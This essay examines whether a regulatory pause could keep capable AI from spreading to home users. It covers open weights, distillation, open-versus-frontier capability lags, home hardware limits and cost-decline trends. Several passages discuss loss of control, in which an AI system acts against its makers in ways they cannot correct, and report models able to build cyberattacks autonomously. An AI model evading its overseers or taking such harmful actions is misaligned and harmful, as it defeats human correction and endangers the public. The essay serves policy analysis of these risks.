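# The spread of capable AI to private individuals, and whether a regulatory pause could stop it

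## What is the argument that capable AI will reach private individuals whatever the law says?

Many people who follow artificial intelligence (AI) expect its most capable forms to reach home computers eventually, and think a government halt to AI development could delay this but never prevent it. In ITPro's *What would pausing AI development actually achieve?* (2023), Greg Benson, a computer scientist at the University of San Francisco, asked how anybody would enforce a pause when individuals can increasingly build and run their own language models. Benson was referring to private individuals, or home users, meaning people who act without the resources of a company, a university or a state, on equipment that a household could buy or rent.

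The argument rests on some facts about how AI systems come into being and how people get hold of them.

### Models, weights and three ways to get them

A model is a program that has learned from examples how to do something, such as writing text or computer code. It consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight. In training, the model makes a guess about an example, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to make the next guess slightly better. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, which produces a file containing the final weights. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model, which means giving it a question and having the computer use the weights to calculate an answer.

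Training a leading AI system costs far more than running one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing such a system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training, which takes the most computation, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. People in the field measure training runs in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A good consumer GPU (a graphics card for home computers that can also run AI models) does roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, so it would need about 32,000 years to do that much computation.

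The easiest way for a person to get capable AI is to use a hosted model, which stays on its owner's servers and answers over the internet. The owner can refuse a request or close an account, so a law that binds the owner also limits what every user can do. Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and copy. Once the file is on somebody's disk, neither the developer nor a government can turn it off remotely.

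The remaining way is to train a model oneself. No household today could train a frontier model (one of the most capable that exist at a given time) from scratch, but few people would start from scratch. They can train an open-weight model a little further, or use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it cannot advance the frontier, but it can spread a capability, even from a hosted model whose owner never published the weights.

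### What a pause can be

A pause is a legal halt to developing AI beyond some limit, for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met. People use the word for quite different proposals.

The best-known example of a fixed moratorium is the one proposed in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that works on large-scale risks. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. The letter called on governments to impose it if the laboratories did not act quickly. It explicitly did not ask for a halt to AI development in general.

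A pause could be a standing cap on AI models, with no end date. In *Pause For Thought* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed a debate among people worried about AI and found that they roughly agreed on what a successful pause would involve. Governments would forbid models above some limit, such as those trained with more computing power than GPT-4, and leave smaller models alone or put them under a licensing agency. They would enforce the limit by tracking high-performance chips domestically and refusing to export them to countries that did not join the pause.

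The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, roughly AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported that lawmakers in both the United States and Britain have since taken up the idea in bills. Even potential allies have criticized the American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary, but Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a permanent ban by one country acting alone. The libertarian magazine Reason objects, in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026),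 that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would outlaw.

Some supporters want only the ability to pause. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

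### The argument in numbered steps

Its proponents seldom write the argument out in full. Laid out, it has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The computing needed for any given level of capability gets cheaper. Chips improve, and so do methods and data, so that the same result takes less computing (this second part goes by the name of algorithmic progress).
2. Nobody can withdraw methods or weights once they are public.
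3. The number of people able to hold a given capability therefore becomes very large, and among very many holders some will defy a ban.
4. One defiant holder can be enough to cause a disaster.
5. So a pause only delays the disaster.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for over two decades, made most of this argument in one paragraph of *AGI Ruin* (2022). He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals people at nearly all mental work. He argued that because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, weaker and weaker actors become able to build a system that could destroy the world. Even if all the powerful actors held back together, he wrote, they would only delay this, unless progress in hardware and software both stopped completely across the whole Earth.

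Alexander reached the same conclusion with a thought experiment in which the government lets only heavily regulated companies own a computer bigger than a laptop. That works at first, because a laptop cannot train a good model. But training methods and laptops improve every year, and at some point, possibly decades away, a laptop will be able to train one. The government must then restrict people to ever more primitive machines or accept that AI is going to happen.

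The third premise rests on a probability calculation. If n people hold a capability, and each independently has a small chance p of defying the law, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million and n is ten million, that chance is 99.995%, so even a law that nearly everyone obeys would almost certainly be broken by someone. But the calculation assumes independence, and would-be offenders tend to face the same obstacles. If a task is beyond what any home user can do, all ten million attempts will fail. The premise is therefore reliable for easy acts, like keeping a forbidden file, but much less so for hard ones, like training a new kind of system in secret.

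### Versions that people run together

"AI will reach individuals anyway" can mean that they will run capable models or that they will train them, and a pause would affect the two differently. A halt to new training would stop the supply of better models but would not remove the weights people have already downloaded. If the pause held, home users would gradually catch up with the best models that existed when it began, and would then have nothing better to download. A more capable model would have to come from someone who trained it illegally or from a developer in a country outside the pause. The claim that a superintelligence will reach home computers despite a pause therefore depends on such training happening, and the fact that people run impressive models at home today does not show that it will.

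The disaster in the fourth premise could also come from either misuse or loss of control. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the model to do harm. In loss of control, the system itself acts against human interests in ways its makers cannot correct, even if whoever switched it on meant well. Yudkowsky means the second. He holds that people must get a dangerously capable system right on the first try, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. On that view, careless or merely curious people are dangerous holders too, which makes p far larger. But the system would have to be far more powerful than one a misuser needs, so it would take longer to reach private individuals.

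The numbered argument, if it succeeds, shows that a pause cannot stop the spread. It leaves open whether slowing the spread is worthwhile, a question that also involves the compute overhang, the computing capacity that could build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump afterwards. Yudkowsky accepts that restraint only provides more time, and he still favors restraint. His *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), published less than a year after *AGI Ruin*, called for shutting all of it down.

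### When is one defiant person enough?

The fourth premise carries more weight than the others, and its truth varies enormously from one harm to the next. Consider fraud with cloned voices. Each swindler robs some number of people, the damage adds up across swindlers, and a law that deters nine in ten of them removes about nine-tenths of the damage. Nobody would call that law futile because it missed the tenth. With a harm that a single person can bring about in full, the sums come out differently:

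| Expected number of people who defy the law | Chance that at least one does | Total damage if each does a fixed amount |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.995% | 100% (starting point) |
| 1 | 63% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 1% |

In the middle column, cutting the number of offenders by 90%, from ten to one, still leaves a 63% chance of catastrophe. Another 90% cut brings the chance below 10%. So even here, the premise makes half-measures nearly pointless, but not enforcement as a whole.

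Most everyday harms belong in the right-hand column, and so do most cyberattacks, since victims recover and defenders learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also points out that a model that can find an unknown flaw in a program helps both an attacker trying to break in and the program's maker, who can repair the flaw first. Cyberattacks do not fit the column perfectly, because an attack on something that many other systems depend on could do much wider damage.

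Among misuse harms, engineered disease is the strongest case for the premise, because a pathogen spreads by itself after one release. The same review cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage over defenders in biology and that AI may increase it. But a home user with a helpful model would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and each of these requirements reduces the number of people who could carry out an attack. Loss of control of a superintelligent system would satisfy the premise completely, if Yudkowsky is right about what such a system could do. However, the first and third premises are hardest to establish for this case, because nobody knows how much computing power such a system would need.

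### Vinge, Joy and Kurzweil

The belief that law cannot hold back AI is much older than today's models. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave a classic version of the argument at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because existing ways of predicting the future would stop working beyond it. He thought that progress would continue even if every government in the world were in "deadly fear" of the outcome. He argued that advances in automation bring such compelling advantages, "economic, military, even artistic", that passing laws against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

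Vinge's argument is about competition. His "someone else" is a rival, most naturally another state or firm, and he did not claim that a lone person at home would build such an AI. His argument doesn't depend on every home having cheap hardware or on there being a madman among millions of people. He also allowed that the singularity might never happen, for example if single brain cells computed far more than most researchers assumed and hardware progress levelled off before machines caught up.

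The competitive pressure Vinge described is visible in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the heads of American AI companies increasingly think a slowdown may soon be necessary, but believe that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Their employees drew the opposite conclusion from Vinge's, reasoning that if no laboratory can stop alone, governments should build a framework that lets them all slow down together. Competition makes a one-sided halt unattractive, but that does not show that a joint halt is impossible.

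Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, extended the argument to private individuals. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) compared the weapons of the twentieth century with three technologies of the twenty-first: genetic engineering, robotics, and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom). Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons tended to require large-scale facilities. Joy feared that the new technologies would require neither rare materials nor large facilities: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." Their products might also copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once. These claims are close to the modern forms of the second and fourth premises. Joy also supplied the first premise, forecasting that computers would be about a million times as powerful by 2030 as the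 personal computers of his day.

He concluded that people should not develop the most dangerous of these technologies at all. He called this relinquishment, and it included limits on the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He recognized that because many companies were developing these technologies for profit, checking that everyone complied would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, which would reduce privacy and compromise trade secrets.

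The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, agreed with him about the dangers but rejected his remedy. Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that giving up a whole field would push it underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise. He also thought no one could give up a field like nanotechnology, because it was the outcome of countless separate projects that all made things smaller. He preferred "fine-grained relinquishment", which meant giving up specific dangerous designs, such as machines that can reproduce in the wild, and adding oversight and defences. One design he liked would make every self-copying machine fetch its instructions from a secure central server. A hosted AI model gives its owner much the same kind of control.

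Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can work. People had feared that viruses would wreck computer networks, yet he estimated the damage at less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He granted that computer viruses do not usually kill anyone, but argued that deadlier threats would meet a far more intense response. That is probably true, but such a response helps only if there is time for it after the first attack. Software makers can release a fix within days, but a vaccine takes longer, and on Yudkowsky's account of superintelligence there would be no chance to respond after the first attack.

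The philosopher Max More, another of Joy's critics, focused on enforcement. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he asked how anyone could stop every company, government and hidden group on Earth when the world had failed to contain nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. He thought coercion on the necessary scale would itself be a nightmare. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed this dilemma into a general theory called the vulnerable world hypothesis.

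### The case against inevitability

Joy's essay also contains what may be the best reply to the spread argument. The United States gave up developing biological weapons without waiting for anyone else to do the same. Joy explained that it did so because the weapons would take enormous effort to create but would then be easy to copy, and would end up with hostile states or terrorists.

The reply, applied to AI, is that cheap hardware spreads only capabilities that already exist. Before a capability can reach a home computer, someone has to create it, and at the frontier only a few organisations can spend the hundreds of millions of dollars required. Then someone has to publish the weights, describe the method, or sell access loosely enough for others to distil the model. People choose whether to take each of these steps, and they don't all make the same choice. The programmer Simon Willison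 (2026) noted that Anthropic, a leading AI company, had not signed an open letter about open-weight models that circulated in the summer of 2026. According to Willison, the company warned in its own statement that people could misuse models for cyber or biological attacks and called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, but denied ever having advocated a ban on open weights.

On this view, the argument that capable AI will spread whatever the law says assumes its conclusion. *What if we just didn't build AGI*, an essay by a recent student of AI safety, similarly complains that, in the wider debate, certain circles treat the arrival of AGI as an axiom and discuss only when it will come and how to live with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which takes no side on policy, also concludes that the technology's path "is not fixed" and depends on choices that developers, governments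 and others have yet to make.

The reply doesn't apply to models that people have already published. It also weakens over time if the first premise is right, because falling costs increase the number of groups whose choices matter, perhaps from a few companies today to thousands of small groups later. How quickly that happens under a pause depends partly on whether algorithms would keep improving as quickly without ever-larger training runs to learn from, and researchers disagree about this.

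Alexander expects AI to be trainable on a laptop one day, but he gave some credit to the case against inevitability. He observed that arguments that a pause is impossible are mostly not arguments against trying, since governments can negotiate a treaty and decline to sign it if too few others join. He also thought that people a century ago would have been astonished to learn how thoroughly California would block housing construction without becoming a police state. Matthew Barnett, a participant in the debate that Alexander was reviewing, answered that the comparison fails because housing rules can tolerate exceptions, whereas a ban on AI in the United States achieves little if somebody can train the same system in Switzerland. That objection depends on the fourth premise. If one exception is enough for catastrophe, Barnett is right and the ban has to be close to perfect. For harms that grow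 with the number of offenders, a leaky ban on AI could work about as well as other leaky laws do.

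## How capable is the AI that people can run at home now?

The best models that anyone can download are three to ten months behind the frontier, depending on the test, but they are much too large for an ordinary home computer. Models that fit on one consumer GPU are further behind, probably by a year or more.

### How researchers measure a lag

Researchers give many models the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. They find when a hosted model first reached the best open-weight model's score. The lag is how much later the open-weight model reached it.

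*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days, using an index designed to track models over time on one scale. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and its score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops. Nobody had done so by 3 December, so the lag had reached 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind that day.

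This kind of measurement shows how long ago hosted models first had the abilities that open-weight models have now. Nobody can yet say how long today's best hosted models will keep their lead. The measurement also counts from the date a company releases a model to the public. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the laboratories' internal models may be longer by an unknown amount.

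### The best open-weight models against the frontier

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, averaged the lag between open and closed models over several months, because a single day's figure can mislead. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026) reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been on average four months behind the best closed ones, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months and 7 points.

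The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on a cybersecurity version of the same index. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where the best hosted models had been six to seven months earlier. Government testers had reached similar results for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, released in June. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2 four months behind on narrow tasks and seven months behind on long simulated attacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable at cyber work than the strongest American hosted models.

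Such a lead can be short. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, because the model could build complete, sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, also had strong cyberattack abilities. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Barry's figures support the same conclusion.

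It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. In cybersecurity, it has narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for earlier open-weight models, while Epoch AI's general figure has risen slightly. In Raschka's series, several flagship releases since 2024 were two to six months behind at launch, with no obvious trend.

A steady lag in months can also mean a widening gap in ability, because the frontier doesn't advance at a constant speed. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose by about 9 points in the ten months to February 2026, when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 157. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If Epoch AI didn't rescale the index in between, the frontier moved nearly twice as far in those nine months, and a four-month lag was a larger gap in ability in November than in February.

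### Do the tests flatter open-weight models?

The questions in a public benchmark may end up in a model's training data, or developers may tune the model until it does well on them. A private benchmark is a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work because its organisers keep the questions secret.

*How far behind are open models* (2026), by the makers of a private benchmark called WeirdML, compared open-weight models with hosted ones on nine public and eight private benchmarks. It divided each benchmark into thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured how long after the first hosted model the first open-weight model passed each one. This gave about 110 measurements. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on the private ones, so the public benchmarks understated the lag by almost a factor of two.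 The lag had been growing on both kinds of benchmark since January 2025.

A change to a popular ranking had a similar effect. On 23 October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Kimi at 55 on its Intelligence Index, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Four days later, the company introduced a new version in which 60% of the index is based on private questions or withheld answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Opus still scored 58, but Kimi fell to 46.

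Private questions may not explain all of that drop, because the company also replaced several tests with harder ones. The WeirdML team's figures may understate Chinese models' abilities, because testers often run these models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret from the developers, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. The team also warns that OpenAI's access to one private mathematics benchmark may have exaggerated the lead of hosted models on that benchmark.

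Even so, these errors would have to be large to cancel a four-month difference. The WeirdML team suspects that the lag on real work is longer still, because the big companies have more varied data and more customer feedback. Eight to ten months is probably the better estimate for unfamiliar tasks, though there may be no lag on particular skills. In that October ranking, for example, Kimi scored highest of any model on a test of work at a computer's command line.

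### What fits in a home computer's memory

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in fast memory, which on a gaming PC means the memory on the graphics card. The space they need is simple to work out:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 16 bits per weight, a common format, a model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 GB. The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, has 32 GB. Home users get around this with quantization, storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, a weight can have only 16 values, so the software rounds it to the nearest one. The model loses a little accuracy, but it shrinks to 16 GB and fits on the card.

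| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical one-card model | 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| A one-trillion-weight model | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2,200 GB | 1,100 GB | 550 GB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 trillion | 6,000 GB | 3,000 GB | 1,500 GB |

Franzen (2026) gives Kimi's size in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. No normal home machine has nearly enough memory to hold it. *Your GPU Determines Your LLM*, a newsletter guide for home users by bhavishyapandit9, lists the usual home machines in 2026, from a laptop with 8 GB of graphics memory to a Mac Studio desktop with 192 GB. Even at 4 bits, Kimi needs nearly eight times the memory of that Mac.

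Besides its weights, a model keeps a cache in memory, which holds intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the conversation so far. In its study of consumer GPUs, Epoch AI allowed 6.6 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for other software, which leaves room on an RTX 5090 for about 40 billion weights. But models that reason at length before answering can write 20,000 tokens, which increases the cache to about 15 GB. By the same arithmetic, only about 25 billion weights would then fit, unless the user compresses the cache.

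### One gaming card against the frontier

That study, *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025), is the most careful measurement of how far home AI lags behind the frontier. Epoch AI collected the scores of the best open-weight models small enough to run on the top gaming card of the time, drew one trend line through them and another through the frontier models, and measured the average distance between the lines. It concluded that models running on a single card costing less than $2,500 could match the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

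| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' votes between answers) | 12.4 months |

A 32-billion-weight model from the Korean company LG scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1, a frontier model, had scored 75% in December 2024.

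The four measures overlap, because the Artificial Analysis index at that time included both question sets. The measure based on people's preferences gave by far the longest lag. That is what one would expect if developers tune small models to well-known tests, and Epoch AI cautioned that the real-world lag might be somewhat longer for this reason.

Newer evidence points to the upper end of the range or beyond it. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, scored 145 on Epoch AI's index as of May 2026. It is a hosted version of a 35-billion-weight model that would fit on an RTX 5090. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April 2025, so the lag is roughly ten months, though uncertainty in the score could change this by several months either way. The score may also overstate the model's ability, since a related Alibaba model with eleven times as many weights scored only about one point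 more.

According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open-weight model of any size was three points behind the leading hosted model on the Artificial Analysis index in September. The best model that fits on one server was ten points behind, and the best that fits on one GPU was twenty-three points behind. If Mozilla's single GPU is a data-centre card, which can have much more memory than a gaming card, home users were even further behind.

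Osman (2026), an enthusiast for home AI, forecast in *The Desktop Frontier* that it would take roughly 18 months, until around the end of 2027, before a single RTX 5090 gaming card could run a model as capable as GLM-5.2. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. If both are right, that level of ability will take about two years to get from the frontier to a gaming card.

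### Buying or renting enough hardware for the largest models

A rich or determined person could use more than one card. Holding Kimi's 1,500 GB would take 47 RTX 5090s, which would cost about $117,000 at the 2025 price, not counting the computers to house and connect them. Ergo would need 18 cards, or about $45,000 at that price. A buyer in late 2026 would probably pay more, since memory chips have become scarce. Eight linked Mac Studios would barely hold Kimi's weights, with hardly any room for the cache.

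A home user with less memory can still run a model of this size, but slowly, by keeping the weights on a disk and loading only those needed for each token. Ergo uses about 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion weights per token. At 4 bits each, these come to 27.5 GB, which a fast drive delivering 10 GB a second would take almost three seconds to supply. An answer that needed 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 15 hours. Keeping the most-used weights in memory would speed this up, but long tasks would still be painfully slow.

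Using someone else's hardware is far cheaper. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens that Kimi reads and $10 per million that it writes, according to Willison. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports a measured speed of 77 tokens a second, so an hour of non-stop writing costs a little under $3. At that rate, $117,000 would pay for nearly five years of continuous output.

This low price is for a share of Moonshot's own servers, and Moonshot can close the account. Because the weights are public, other companies can host Kimi too, or a customer can rent a group of servers and load a private copy. Renting whole servers costs more than sharing them, but no model developer can refuse a request, although the owner of the servers still can.

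### Which capabilities are where

People can already run competent assistants at home for writing, routine programming and answering technical questions. These assistants are about as capable as the best models were in the spring of 2025, and they need supervision. A programmer commenting on *How far behind are open models* described using a 27-billion-weight model alongside a much stronger hosted one. The programmer sometimes preferred the smaller model because it automated the boring work, but they still had to keep checking and understanding the code.

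GLM-5.3 can build sophisticated cyberattacks with little human help and is free to download, but most people would have to rent servers to use it. If Osman is right that even GLM-5.2's abilities are still about a year away from running on a single gaming card, few households can run anything like GLM-5.3 at a practical speed unless they can spend tens of thousands of dollars on hardware.

The weights of the frontier models exist only on their owners' servers. Anyone can pay to use Claude Fable 5.2, but only on Anthropic's terms, and the public has no access to models that the laboratories haven't released. At present, this matters most in scientific research. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis tested whether models could carry out research tasks on a computer from start to finish. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of the tasks, Kimi completed 34%, and the best model whose weights people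 could download then completed 13%.

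## Why does the same level of AI capability become cheaper each year?

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that could label photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of images, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace falls like this to two causes: chips do more work per dollar, and better methods need less work for the same result. They write the relationship as

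p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training, f_h turns money into computing, and f_a turns computing into performance. If chips do h times as much work per dollar each year, and methods need a times less work, then the cost of any fixed level of performance falls by a factor of a × h a year. The first premise of the spread argument therefore depends on how large a and h are, and on whether they would stay that large during a pause.

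### Better methods and better data

Algorithmic progress includes new network designs, better training procedures and cleaner data. In a well-known example from the Chinese company DeepSeek, three new techniques helped its V3 model beat every other open-weight model of its kind with a tenth of the computing used for the next best, Meta's Llama 3, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). One of the techniques improved the "mixture of experts", a design in which only a few parts of a large network process each token.

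The usual historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 231 results from 2012 to 2023 that showed how well language models predicted the next word in standard texts. They began with a formula for the prediction error,

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. They then supposed that each year of progress acts as if it multiplied N and D by fixed factors, so that a newer model performs like an older one with more weights and more text. Fitting this to the data, they found that the computing needed for a given error halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Halving every 8 months means a 2.8-fold fall each year, which people usually round to 3.

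Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which put many benchmarks on one scale, estimated a factor of about 6 a year, with results for individual model families ranging from 1 to 50. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, now guesses a factor of 10 a year for all training, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Ho says in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this guess could easily change.

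The highest figure is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. For each capability level, MIRI researcher Aaron Scher looked for models that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model. The computation needed fell 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the trends, although Ho lists Scher's overall guess as 20-fold.

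The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and left out the later stages that have produced many recent gains. Scher measured how fast developers catch up with a level of capability already reached, which is easier than reaching it first and more relevant to private individuals. The data are also thin. GPT-5 appeared about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and matched it with about a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolated over a year, that comparison implies an implausible 244-million-fold improvement. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 study estimated.

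A threefold improvement each year is a reasonable middle assumption for traditional pre-training, but it is probably too low for matching known results using every available method.

### Better chips

Chips improve more slowly. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that performance per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which is growth of 1.4 times a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses 1.3. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the figure at 1.49 since 2023, though performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

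AI chips do far more work per dollar than they used to, even though each chip costs more. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, adjusted for inflation, but does about 200 times the work. A company buying thousands of chips gets the full 37-fold gain per dollar. A household cannot buy part of a GB300, so it has to rent one by the hour or wait for similar improvements in gaming cards.

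### Distillation and the price of running a model

Distillation can cut the cost of a known capability much faster than either of these trends. An early case was DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of a larger one, BERT. Ho reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 40% fewer weights and took 3% as much computing to train. That 3% excludes the computing used to train BERT itself. Some measurements of algorithmic progress include distilled models, and so count savings that depend on a larger model's training as if they came from new algorithms.

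Running a model has become cheaper as well. Epoch AI found that the price per token for equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The paper then looks only at open models, to control for competition, and removes the effect of falling hardware prices. This leaves a factor of about 3 a year, which it attributes to algorithms. A smaller model that does the work of last year's larger one costs less to run in a data centre, and it may also fit on a home user's gaming card.

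### Who reaches a new capability first?

In the model of Pilz and colleagues, falling costs have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders move ahead while everyone else reaches the level those spenders had earlier.

Suppose a company can spend $100 million on training, a small firm $100,000 and a hobbyist $1,000. At first, training a model with capability X costs $100 million, so only the company can afford it. A few years later the small firm can train one, and some time after that the hobbyist can. By then $100 million buys 100,000 times as much effective computing as it did at the start, and the company has probably found capabilities Y and Z.

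Big spenders also raise their budgets. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5 times. With algorithms improving 3 times a year, the leading companies' effective computing power grows about 15-fold annually, compared with about 4-fold for a hobbyist whose budget stays the same. This can't last, because at 3.5 times a year a $100 million training run would cost $2 trillion within eight years. Leading companies also keep their best methods secret, so the hobbyist may not get the full 4-fold growth either.

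If dangerous capabilities need high performance, the largest developers should encounter them first. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of these few companies can address the most severe risks, "at least for a time". If someone notices the danger before other developers catch up, the company could warn the government and use its stronger model to find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

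The paper acknowledges several exceptions. A developer may release a model without discovering what it can do. Some fields favour the attacker so heavily that a better model does little to help the defender. For example, the paper suggests that even a very good protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A few dangerous capabilities may also need little computing power. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3.

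Performance on some tasks also has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more no longer gives an advantage. If a dangerous skill has a similar ceiling, the leaders' head start in it will shrink to nothing.

### How long until a $100 million model costs $1,000?

With yearly improvement factors a for algorithms and h for hardware, the time for a cost to fall from C₀ to C₁ is

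t = ln(C₀/C₁) ÷ ln(a × h)

If a = 3 and h = 1.35, which are within the range of the estimates above, cost falls by a factor of 4.05 each year. A training run that costs $100 million today would then become cheaper as follows.

| Assumption | Yearly fall in cost | Years to $100,000 | Years to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 3×, chips 1.35× | 4.05× | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| Algorithms 10×, chips 1.35× | 13.5× | 2.7 | 4.4 |
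| Algorithms 3×, chips frozen | 3× | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| Algorithms frozen, chips 1.35× | 1.35× | 23 | 38 |
| Both frozen | none | never | never |

Halting progress in chips would delay the fall in cost to $1,000 by only about two years, whereas halting progress in algorithms would delay it by thirty. A pause that controlled hardware but left research alone would therefore do little to delay it.

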